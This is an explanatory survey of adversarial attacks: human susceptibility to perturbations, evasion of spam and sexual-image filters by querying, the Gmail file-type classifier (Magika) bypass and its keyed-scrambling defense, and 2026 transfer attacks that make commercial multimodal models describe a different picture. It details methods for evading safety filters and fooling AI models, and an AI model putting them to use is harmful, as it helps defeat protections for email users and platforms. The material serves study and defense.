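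Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 barely affected people's answers, but those computed on an adversarially trained version changed them about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect. The results changed little when the viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so very brief viewing doesn't explain them.

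The surrogate probably matters so much because adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, so the attack has to alter larger features that people also use and begins to add features of the other animal. But people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similar robust network did for the same disruption.

The result also complicates the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the image's true meaning to stay the same. Elsayed and colleagues had checked this by asking what a person with unlimited time would see. If such a person sees a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the picture arguably no longer shows a dog. Gaziv and colleagues didn't test viewing times beyond 800 milliseconds, so their experiment doesn't establish how many of the images deceived people and how many had changed in meaning.

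The changes they allowed were also large. Changing every value by 4/255, the most that RobustBench usually allows for ImageNet, gives a total change with a length of only about 6 in an image of this size. The robust network that produced the strongest effects was trained against changes of length 3.

### What this does to the ceiling on robust accuracy

Attacks can create the same problem within a standard limit on the size of the change, at least on small images. The record CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images attacked with ε = 8/255. Three members of the research team then tried to label the misclassified images. The figures imply that they averaged about 64% correct. All three did considerably better on the original versions of the same images.

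The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clearly. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. These are the closest examples so far to the illusions in Goodfellow's argument. But these images make up less than 3% of the test images, and they appear when the attack targets a very robust network.

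If the images that the network got right are also easy for people, the average person would score 90.46% on the whole set. On this estimate, the network's 73.71% is about 17 points below human performance and about 26 points below a perfect score. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give the original label even when people no longer think it fits.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points. The invalid images therefore don't explain why the network does worse than people, though they help explain why the highest achievable score on the benchmark is below 100%.

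The human estimate is close to the roughly 90% at which the same paper predicts robust accuracy will stop improving. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three of the researchers and assumes they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly. It also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attacks targeted the network, not the people. A different network would fail on a different set of images. If attacks on more robust networks have to make more meaningful changes, the share of invalid images could grow as networks improve.

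### Where robust networks and people still disagree

Robust networks share some of our sensitivities. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used 1,008 artificial images to test whether such networks also see roughly as we do. They searched an image generator for pictures that one robust ImageNet network put in one class, such as "lion", and another put in a different class, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image.

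People largely agreed with one another. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the others who saw the image 85–87% of the time, but each of the four networks used to make the images matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time.

The average over all four networks has to be 50%, because whichever label a person picks, exactly one of the two networks gives the same label. That result is therefore less damaging to the networks than it sounds. The finding is that none of them did much better than the others, although a network that drew the line between classes where people do could have scored about 86% while the others scored lower.

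Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, provide a better comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks didn't agree with people noticeably more often. However, the images were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so such networks and people probably disagree less often about ordinary pictures.

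These images were made without starting from an original image or limiting the size of the perturbation. Adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer the same for images close to real photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that it gives no direct guidance about where decision boundaries should lie farther from those photographs.

Two papers also found that robust networks only partly resemble us. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered images in ways that a network's units don't respond to. People recognized the altered images better when the network was robust, but some of the changes it didn't respond to were still peculiar to that network. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The networks were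 very similar to one another but differed from the monkeys' brains.

Networks can also recognize images that people cannot. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures so heavily that they became colored noise, yet the network still labeled them correctly with nearly full confidence. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while that of a second network, used in place of a human viewer, fell to 48.5%. Only five people were tested, so the size of the human effect is uncertain. The second network may also be a poor substitute for a human viewer, because networks and people judge altered images so differently.

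The evidence therefore supports Goodfellow's claim that human and machine perception differ, but not his assumption that the same perturbations don't affect people. People and ordinary networks respond to some of the same faint patterns. These patterns can outweigh everything else in the image when a network classifies it, but they change people's answers only in a few close cases. Adversarial training reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

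His more practical point, that correct classification is possible, also holds. People with time to look can still name what an image shows after changes of ε = 16 made to fool networks. But those changes weren't optimized against human brains, so human vision doesn't prove that a classifier can resist every change of that size.

### Human illusions shown to models

Researchers have recently tested AI models on visual illusions that fool people. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two models from the same developer that take in images and answer in words. For many classical illusions, the models gave the answers that people typically give, and they kept giving them after being told the truth about the figure, much as a person who knows that two lines are equal still sees one as longer.

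For figures in which people see movement or a surface that isn't there, the models gave the same answers about similar-looking control images that don't produce the effect in people. Some of the models' apparent illusions were therefore probably not illusions, and the models may have learned how people describe such figures.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes models' mistakes on illusions to their training data. Nearly every picture online that looks like a famous illusion really is one, so a model can learn to give the standard answer without comparing the lines or colors in the image. A 2026 competition tests for this by including altered figures in which the usual effect no longer holds.

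## Email filters, from yes-or-no probing to Gmail in 2025

Lipton conceded in his KDnuggets post that a spammer can see which emails Google's filter blocks. Ten years earlier, two researchers had measured how much a spammer can learn from this information alone.

### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many yes-or-no answers an attacker needs to get past a linear filter. Such a filter blocks an email when its weighted score, w · x, is above a threshold. The attacker only has to find an email that gets through and differs as little as possible from the one they want to send, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

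Suppose the attacker can set each feature to any number. The attacker takes a blocked email and changes its features one at a time to match those of an accepted email. When the verdict flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. By adjusting that feature in smaller steps, the attacker can produce an email at a known distance from the threshold, measured in units of that feature's weight. The attacker then finds every other weight by measuring how far each feature has to move from that email before the verdict changes. If the email is 1 unit from the threshold and the verdict flips when a feature has moved by 4, that feature's weight is 1/4 of the first feature's weight.

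Each of these searches is short, because the attacker can double the change until the filter's decision flips and then keep halving the interval. At 15 queries per feature, an attacker could recover all the weights of a filter with 1,000 features in about 15,000 queries. The attacker can then get past the filter with the least effort by changing only the feature with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it. This is essentially the attack on logistic regression that Lipton described, but without access to the model.

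Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, which makes the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight changes the verdict only when the other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination can take an enormous search, though a word with so little weight is of little use to a spammer.

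They therefore designed a method that doesn't need to learn every weight. It starts from an accepted email and works back toward the spam, undoing changes or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. They proved that it never ends up with more than twice the smallest possible number of changed words.

To test the method, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. One was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email. The other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. The median attack changed 10–12 words to get past logistic regression and 23–34 to get past naive Bayes, depending on which words the attacker could use. At least half of the successful attacks came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes.

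The number of queries varied much more. The median was about 9,000 for logistic regression when the attacker used 1,000 random words, and 261,000 for naive Bayes when the attacker used a whole dictionary. The worst case took more than six million. In 16.3% of attempts against naive Bayes and 27.6% against logistic regression, the attack couldn't start because swapping the words in the two starting emails didn't change the filter's classification.

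### Words that work in any email

A spammer would rather have a list of words that helps any email get past the filter than send thousands of queries to disguise one. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, measured how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through. The table gives its best results, with the number of test emails in parentheses.

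| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| From public text, with no feedback | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| The first helpful words that testing finds | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| The most helpful words that testing finds | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

A few thousand verdicts cut the number of words by about half for naive Bayes and by almost seven-eighths for logistic regression. Seeing verdicts therefore helps Lipton's spammer, at least against filters this simple.

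The top row shows that the filters were also vulnerable to an attacker who sent no test emails. The attacker picked words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. This resembles a transfer attack, with public text in place of the filter's training data. Random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been adding them.

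Logistic regression was the better filter on ordinary email, missing 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms. But it was easier to evade when attackers could test messages against it, because it relied more heavily on particular words. Adding the single most effective word gave a typical blocked spam 63% of the weight it needed to get past logistic regression, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

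An attacker can justify more test emails when the mailing is larger. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The only effective defense Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–99.9%. After retraining with 5,000 recent messages, including disguised spam, added to the data and given extra weight, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The test used the same word lists before and after retraining, so it didn't measure how quickly a spammer could find new ones. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that a filter could retrain faster.

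All these results come from filters the researchers trained themselves, not from Hotmail's live system. Those filters used only the email itself, while a commercial service can combine several kinds of detection.

### A commercial filter that revealed its scores

Researchers got past a commercial filter in 2019, with more information than Lipton's spammer had. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the email protection product sold by the security company Proofpoint had been writing its scores into the headers of emails. The researchers trained a copy of the product's model on those scores, then used what they learned from the copy to bypass the live system.

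Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used another detection engine, which updated in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint has an interest in playing down the problem, but Lowd and Meek had also found frequent updating effective. The company also told customers how to stop the scores from reaching outsiders.

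This was a surrogate attack like those on the digit classifiers, except that the target supplied scores as well as labels. The company included the scores for customers who wanted to see how the filter had rated their mail, so nobody had to break into the company to get them.

### Labels alone against image networks

A neural network has no single list of weights that applies to every input, so the method for linear filters doesn't carry over. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on large image networks. As outlined in the first section, it moves a misclassified image toward the original. Each step combines a random sideways move, at the same distance from the original, with a small move closer. If too few sideways moves succeed, the attack takes smaller steps.

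The attack found changes almost as small as those found with full access, but it took much more work. On the network ResNet-50, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to finish. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 ordinary runs of the network and 37 gradient calculations, so having the parameters reduced the work by a factor of more than 20,000.

An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop much sooner. In one example, the attack started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and changed it to look more like a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image clearly looked like a cat to people, with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

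Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities, using only the name each model returned. The attack worked on the handful of images they showed, but these models were harder to fool than the research networks. The changes were typically 3–10% of a pixel's range, compared with about 0.03% on ResNet-50, and left slightly noticeable noise in some images.

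### What blocked queries cost

Later attacks needed far fewer queries, but the total can be misleading. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a security filter doesn't treat all queries alike. A social network will accept thousands of harmless photographs from one user, but may suspend an account after a few that it classifies as pornographic. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

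cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter blocks, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a blocked one.

They ran existing label-only attacks on ResNet-50 and counted a query as blocked if the network still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries per image. The target was a change of Euclidean length 10 for the attacks in the top four rows and at most 8/255 per pixel for RayS, so the RayS total isn't directly comparable with the others.

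| Attack | Total queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 |

At least half of the queries in every attack were blocked. These attacks probe the decision boundary by testing points on both sides of it, and every point on the wrong side is blocked, which counts against the attacker.

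An attacker can get fewer queries blocked by making more queries in total. Suppose the attacker has an accepted image and wants to find how far it can move toward the blocked original, to within a thousandth of the distance. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, of which about half are blocked. Moving in steps of one thousandth until the first rejection takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is blocked. As a compromise, the attacker can take steps of about 32 thousandths until the first rejection, then go back one step and continue in single thousandths. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are blocked.

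Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to make a stealthier version of RayS, then tested both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and 172 of them were blocked. The stealthier version needed 311 queries, and 79 were blocked. The changes were noticeable but didn't hide what the pictures showed. The detector was harder to fool than the research models, presumably because it accepted only ordinary image files with 256 levels per color, which prevented the very fine adjustments the attack normally relies on.

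The detector they attacked charged the same for every query and didn't penalize blocked ones. To estimate how many accounts an attacker would need on a platform that does, they used Meta's published policy, under which seven violations lead to a one-day posting restriction. If the attacker abandons each account at that point, the original attack uses up 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. Accounts are for sale, so the restrictions make an attack more expensive but not impossible.

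The trade-off is much worse for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change. A stealthy version of HopSkipJump made about a third fewer blocked queries but roughly 1,400 times as many accepted ones. That is about 340 fewer blocked queries and 1.1 million more accepted ones, so by the formula above, the stealthy version is better only if a blocked query is at least 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an accepted one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from platform rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear whether this attack would be worthwhile.

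In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) show how accepted queries add up. The social network X allows 2,400 posts per account per day and, they assume, suspends an account after about ten violations. If an attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit, 100 blocked queries would use up 10 accounts and a million accepted queries about 400. Their attack takes both kinds of query into account. For example, it tests a point closer to the accepted end of an interval instead of the midpoint, and the higher the penalty for a blocked query, the closer that point is. They report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings.

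*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) is more skeptical, arguing that even a few hundred blocked queries are plenty to alert a defender. This is plausible for a service that watches individual users, but it depends on whether the service can tell that the queries come from the same attacker.

The objection also applies to the 2005 attacks on spam filters. The simpler search for helpful words adds one word at a time to an email that the filter only just blocks, which only a helpful word can get through. More than 60% of the time, it found 100 such words in under 1,000 queries, so the filter blocked up to 900 test emails. Under a rule of seven violations per account, those blocked emails would use up about 130 accounts. But spammers already send many emails that filters block, and test emails spread across many senders might look like ordinary spam.

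### The model that sorted Gmail's attachments

In October 2025, a team mostly from Google and Google DeepMind reported an attack on Gmail that required almost no querying. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for known signs of malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialized scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs.

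Magika, a small neural network, was one of the tools that identified file types. Google had released it publicly in early 2024, and Gmail was using the same parameters. Anyone could therefore download the model and compute its gradients, as in any white-box attack. The team checked that the versions matched by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behavior with the public model's.

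An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious file sent to a scanner designed for something else, which is less likely to recognize it. This is much easier than fooling the specialized scanner. Magika's makers had never presented it as resistant to adversarial examples, and had said they looked forward to seeing some. Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than older tools on many ordinary files.

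The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognized at the time. They looked for the bytes whose values most affected the model's output and changed as few of them as possible. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files, and changing fewer than three was enough for more than half of them.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Five bytes are therefore about 0.3% of its input, though they are a far smaller share of a file of several megabytes. Nasr and colleagues consider this 0.3% similar to the relative size of other adversarial attacks. An attacker can also ignore the rest of the file, because Magika doesn't read it.

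Many of those altered files would no longer have worked, because changing an arbitrary byte can make a file unreadable. The team therefore ran another test on seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and programs. This time it changed only parts that don't affect how the file works, and changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate. With enough changes, the model misclassified every file, although Office documents needed the most.

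The 1,130 files came from Magika's test set, which covers file types in general and isn't a collection of malware. An attack counted as a success if Magika misidentified the file's type, not if a malicious file reached someone's inbox. The researchers confirmed that the few malicious files used in the Gmail demonstration still did their harm, but they didn't check this for any others.

For that demonstration, the researchers chose one malicious PDF that popular antivirus products didn't already detect. They altered its contents to fool Magika and the older file-type tools, and they also had to change its name because Gmail's treatment of an attachment depends on both. Gmail then delivered the file to another account they controlled. The renamed file might not open on a recipient's computer, although it opened normally on one version of Linux. This single success shows that the attack was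 possible, but it doesn't establish how often it would work against Gmail.

Google's help also made the study easier than a real attack. The Gmail team gave permission, and Magika's developers supplied the test files. But the model itself, which mattered most, was available to everyone.

### Keeping the production model different

The obvious remedy is to release one version of the model and use another. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making the versions differ. They assumed well-equipped attackers who could train surrogates on similar files, and collected 20 million files for this purpose.

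| How the private model differs | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrained from a different random start | 35% success with 10 bytes changed and one surrogate, rising toward the white-box rate with more surrogates |
| Different network design | Lower success with one surrogate, higher with a varied group of them |
| Reads different parts of the file | Over 90% success when the attacker trained enough surrogates, up to 4,096 |
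| Adversarial training against 10-byte changes | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and larger changes still worked |
| Scrambles the bytes with a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes changed |

The 35% is much lower than the white-box results, but it is still high for an attacker who can try again. Using several surrogates helps because the attack then depends less on the quirks of any one model.

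The team also tried to make the public and private models less alike by adjusting the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, while keeping its answers accurate. This lowers the cosine in the formula that predicts how well an attack transfers. The adjustment helped against an attacker who used only the public model, but attackers who trained more models with the same procedure regained much of their success.

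The best defense scrambles each file's bytes before the network reads them, using part of AES, a standard encryption method controlled by a secret key. Full AES mixes the data many times, so even a tiny change to the input makes the output look completely different, and a network could learn little from the result. The researchers therefore used a single round of mixing, which hides enough to mislead an attacker but leaves patterns that the network can learn. The scrambling had little effect on accuracy and took less than a millionth of a second per file.

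An attacker can train surrogates with other keys, but inputs that fool them are much less likely to fool a model trained with the secret key. Even with 512 surrogates, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors. Google has since put the defense into Gmail, and the team says the attacks it described no longer work there.

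The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defenses, but it's a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. People don't look at an attachment's bytes the way they look at a photograph, and many common formats leave room for far more than 50 harmless changes. The researchers acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more. The defense also depends on keeping the key secret, and it doesn't rule out a query attack on the production model. Such an attack would require sending Gmail many files and would face the difficulties described above.

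### Access through released and shared parts

Lipton's remark about Google's spam filter is still literally true, since the researchers didn't obtain that filter and Magika doesn't decide what is spam. But he treats the filter as one secret object, and an email service has many parts. An attacker may need only the weakest part, and one of Gmail's parts was available for download.

Attackers can therefore sometimes mount a white-box attack on a commercial product without a leak or a break-in, because the company has published the model that the product uses. They are then in a stronger position than Goodfellow's reply assumed, because their surrogate is identical to the target and the attack loses no effectiveness in transfer.

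Publishing the model also lets outside researchers test it before criminals exploit it. Nasr and colleagues hope their study will encourage companies to release more security tools. They claim only that, with their defense, having the public model does not help anyone attack the private one.

That protects Gmail, but other organizations use Magika too. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and a new model that recognizes over 200 file types. According to the project page for Google's *Magika*, VirusTotal and abuse.ch, which collect and analyze malware, have also integrated it. Any organization that uses the public parameters to choose a scanner, without a secret version of its own, has the same weakness Gmail had before the study. The new model may correctly identify files made to fool the old one, but its parameters are also public,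 so an attacker can compute new changes to fool it.

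## Altered images shown to commercial AI models in 2026

The researchers who fooled Gmail could download the model they were attacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their main AI models secret, so an attacker trying to make one misread a picture must either query the model or use a surrogate. Four papers from 2026 tested surrogate-based attacks on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take in images and answer in words. The attacks were targeted, meaning they succeeded only if the model described a particular other picture.

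### Making one picture read as another

An MLLM usually contains a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those lists to write an answer. Companies don't publish the encoders in their commercial models, but anyone can download CLIP, an encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. All four papers use several versions of CLIP as surrogates, sometimes alongside other open models.

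The attacker picks a source image x and an unrelated target image t, then looks for a small change that makes x resemble t to the surrogates:

maximize over δ the average of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(t)), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here fᵢ is the output of surrogate i, and the cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attack typically takes 300 small steps along the surrogates' gradients. It has a lot of freedom because it can adjust all 150,528 values in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, while some versions of CLIP summarize an image in only 512 numbers.

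This can fool a model the attacker has never queried because encoders trained on similar data tend to represent images similarly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured the similarity between two versions of CLIP and the encoders of two open MLLMs, using 1,000 captioned photographs. Their measure is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where each row of X or Y is one network's output for one photograph, after subtracting that network's average output. The result is 1 if both networks agree completely on which photographs are alike, even if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. In some cases the networks agreed most closely slightly before their final layers, while earlier attacks had matched only the final layer. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model, so the best evidence that closed models also resemble CLIP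 is that the attacks work on them.

Nie and colleagues used this finding to design O-Attack, published in September 2026. It matches several late layers at once, and it also pulls the image toward captions of the target and away from captions of the source. At each step, it tries ten random crops and randomly switches off small parts of the surrogates. It then minimizes

−(mean similarity) + λ · (variance of the similarity)

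across the surrogates and crops, where λ sets how much disagreement counts. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates, and another scores 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, but the variance is 0.08 for the first and zero for the second, so the attack prefers the second, which is less likely to depend on one surrogate's quirks.

FRA-Attack, from May 2026, addresses the same problem by smoothing the gradient. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that the finest patterns in a surrogate's gradient are mostly peculiar to that surrogate. They split the gradient into patterns from broad to fine and multiply each by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the broadest to 1 for the finest, so a pattern halfway along the scale keeps about 35% of its strength. In a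 test on six models, this raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 69.0%, but an exponent of 3 lowered it to 53.5%.

### Success rates on commercial models

The main tests of three attacks followed nearly the same procedure. The researchers paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen targets and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255. The commercial model then described both the altered image and the target image, and another AI model rated how similar the two descriptions were from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5.

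*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents the third attack, IAU-FOA. The attack matches groups of image patches as well as the whole image, and optimizes the perturbation under many changes of brightness and color balance. The paper counts a rating of exactly 0.5 as a success, which slightly favors the attack if the judge often gives round numbers.

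| Model | FRA-Attack (May) | O-Attack (September) | IAU-FOA (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 77.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | – | – | 55.7–61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 80.9% | 78.9% |
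| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2% |

O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok. In one example, several models described an altered photograph of an ostrich as people riding an elephant. These success rates are far higher than those in the 2022 tests of commercial image-labeling services, even though the attacker's goal is harder to achieve.

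Most of the improvement is recent. Yuan and colleagues also ran four older attacks on 100 of the image pairs, and each succeeded 0–1% of the time on every closed model they tested. M-Attack's 2025 paper reported over 90% success against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the three papers that tested it on GPT-5.4, it succeeded only 22–29% of the time. Newer models seem to resist older attacks, but researchers have found stronger attacks within months.

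The most recent models in these papers are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026. IAU-FOA's average success rate was 66.7% on these models, compared with 75.0% on the six slightly older models in the main test. The best rival attack's success rate fell from 58.9% to 45.2%, so the newer group was probably harder to fool in general, though IAU-FOA fooled Gemini 3.7 Flash more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Companies have released newer models since then.

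Altered images can make models answer specific questions wrongly as well as misdescribe the picture. Nie and colleagues altered 300 photographs and asked six commercial models questions about what the original pictures showed. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the unaltered photographs to 16.1% on the altered ones. They hadn't optimized the attack for any of those questions.

### What the judge counts as a match

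A rating of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard. Under the judge's instructions, 0.5–0.7 means the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or lack some details, 0.7–0.8 means the subject and core meaning match, and 1.0 means the descriptions are nearly identical in meaning. Yuan and colleagues recalculated FRA-Attack's success rates at several thresholds.

| Rating required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
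|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Above 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The same images and answers can therefore give a success rate of 75.4% or 3.8% on GPT-5.4, depending on the threshold. The 0.9 threshold, which gives the lowest figure, is probably too strict, since two people's descriptions of the same photograph might not reach it. The 0.7 row seems the best guide to how often the model clearly described the target's main subject.

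The loosest threshold, 0.3, may count some failed attacks as successes. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the four older attacks passed it 54–68% of the time, although they had almost no effect on most other models. Gemma's descriptions of unrelated pictures may be similar enough to pass.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't rely on similarity ratings. They picked up to three keywords from each description of a target and looked for them in the description of the altered image. GPT-5.4's descriptions included at least one keyword for 73% of the images and every keyword for 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92% and 28%.

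In many successful attacks, the model's description mixes the original picture with the target picture. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a Yamaha truck or boat. A few models mentioned a problem with the image. Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model, called one altered image distorted and glitched, but still described the boats from the target. Attacks on Seed 2.0 succeeded 49.2% of the time, the lowest rate among the 24 models.

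Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, compared the judge's ratings with human ratings. Three people read 300 answers from three commercial models, without seeing the judge's ratings, and decided whether each answer matched the target. By majority vote, 77.7% of the answers were successes, compared with 79.3% by the judge's ratings. The majority vote and the judge's rating agreed on 93.7% of the answers.

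This is good evidence that the judge isn't inventing matches. People's close agreement with a threshold of 0.3 is more surprising, since under the usual instructions, ratings of 0.3–0.5 mean related but not highly similar. The people may have accepted loose matches too. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold to 0.5 for VISTA, a version of their attack, its success rate fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

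Their paper also reports much lower success rates for existing attacks than the other papers do. In their tests, M-Attack passed the 0.3 threshold on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 9% of 100 images. Yuan and colleagues reported 77.0% for the same attack, model and threshold, using 1,000 images. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the two teams must have run the attack, prepared the images or accessed the model differently. VISTA's apparent lead of at least 44 points over earlier attacks on Claude depends on these unusually low figures. Its best result on Claude, 70%, is lower than Yuan and colleagues' result for M-Attack.

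### Budgets, surrogates and tuning

The perturbation budget matters about as much as the threshold. O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.4% on six commercial models at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. FRA-Attack's averaged 60.0% on three models at 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, the usual RobustBench budget for ImageNet. VISTA succeeded 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255, but no more than 5% at 8/255. Reliable targeted attacks on these closed models therefore need much larger changes than those used in most tests of defended classifiers.

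Some older attacks do poorly partly because of the limit. AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator to build the altered picture, scored 0–1% on closed models when Yuan and colleagues held it to 16/255. When Jia and colleagues ran it with its original settings, without that limit, it succeeded 32.4% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8.

FRA-Attack also relies heavily on having several surrogates. With only one of the smaller versions of CLIP, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. O-Attack still averaged 60.0% across six models with a single surrogate. This difference suggests that a better method can partly replace a larger collection of surrogates, though some of it may come from which surrogate each team kept. Needing several surrogates isn't much of an obstacle for a real attacker, because they are all free to download.

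Attackers don't need much computing power either. O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card. A faster version, which takes about a minute and a half, still averaged 71.7% on the six models. Nie and colleagues have published their code, as have Jia and colleagues.

O-Attack, FRA-Attack and IAU-FOA never query the commercial model while making an image, but the researchers used commercial models to tune at least two of them. Yuan and colleagues tried different amounts of gradient smoothing on a group of models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the amount that worked best. Jia and colleagues chose three of their settings by testing them on the same six commercial models that appear in their main results. An attacker who copies the published settings benefits from those queries without sending any, but the benefit could shrink on later models.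 The newer models in the August test weren't used to choose the settings, and IAU-FOA still beat the best rival by 21.5 points.

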